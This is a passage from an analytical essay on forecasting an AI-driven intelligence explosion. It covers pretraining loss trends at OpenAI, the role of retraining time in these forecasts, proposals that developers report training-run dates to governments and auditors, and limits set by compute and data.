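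Loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

A steeper fall in loss does not necessarily mean that training efficiency improved faster. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI did not publish how much each model used. Even the total improvement in effective training compute is hard to calculate, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the part of the loss above an unavoidable minimum falls as effective compute to the power −0.15, an exponent chosen for illustration. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then represents very different improvements, depending on the minimum:

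| Lowest possible loss | Increase in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7× |
| 0.5 | 21× |
| 0.6 | 82× |

The shape of the curve may also be partly a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He says that Ord also suspects an artefact, though he doubts it himself.

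The chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, a high share of progress needed no new pretraining run. However, OpenAI may have pretrained a new model that reached the same loss with much less compute, which the chart wouldn't show.

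Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. Loss fell substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model's loss is lower still. A forecast based on 2023 to 2025 would therefore probably overestimate the share of progress that now comes without retraining. Pachocki thinks a surge of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, many of the new methods will need a new training run to take effect.

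Loss can also help distinguish new pretrained models from upgrades of old ones. Reinforcement learning and better reasoning can make a model far more capable without reducing its pretraining loss, so a large fall in loss, unlike a new version number, is a sign of new pretraining. GPT-5.5's loss is about the same as GPT-4.5's, while GPT-6.2's is well below both, so OpenAI must have done substantial pretraining between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, either from scratch or by continuing from older weights. Estimating generation time from the record also requires knowing when each run began and when each model started helping with research.

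### What developers could report

Direct evidence on time-intensive processes is lacking, so Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to tell them and independent auditors about bottlenecks, including training runs and experiments. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI in companies' own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Chan and colleagues also want data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers, which would help estimate r.

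Ord's proposal that frontier companies should have to report their generation times is narrower and more useful for this estimate. It would help a lot if developers reported four dates for each model: when they settled the training recipe, when pretraining began, when it ended, and when the model started to do AI research. They would also have to say whether training started from existing weights, because otherwise three upgrades of one pretrained model could look like three very short generations.

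Such a report would rule out parts of the scenario table. If frontier runs already took 30 days, the 100-day row would no longer apply, and the slowest N = 3 forecast with some immediate progress would fall from 11.5 months to 7.4. If runs still took 100 days after a year in which progress had doubled, it would be harder to believe that developers will automatically shorten them as automation advances. Repeated reports would also show whether progress sped up because generations got shorter or because each one brought larger improvements.

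Companies disagree about how much to disclose. OpenAI says that labs should be required to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but withheld much of the evidence from the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This objection applies more to publishing training methods than to publishing the dates of training runs. But the dates would show how long a run took, which could reveal roughly how much compute it used when combined with an estimate of the company's chips. Reporting the dates confidentially to auditors would mostly avoid this problem, although independent forecasters would then have to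 rely on the auditors' conclusions.

### Compute and data

Retraining mainly affects when an explosion happens, whereas shortages of compute or data could prevent one. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove that limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Researchers may be able to avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments. The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028, but in mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from those that succeed. In fields such as biology, useful feedback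 may require slow, expensive real-world work. Retraining also uses chips that could have run experiments, and retraining with a new method that needs more data may have to wait for that data. If a forecast ignores both shortages, adding a few months for retraining would therefore still give too early a date, and the explosion may never happen.
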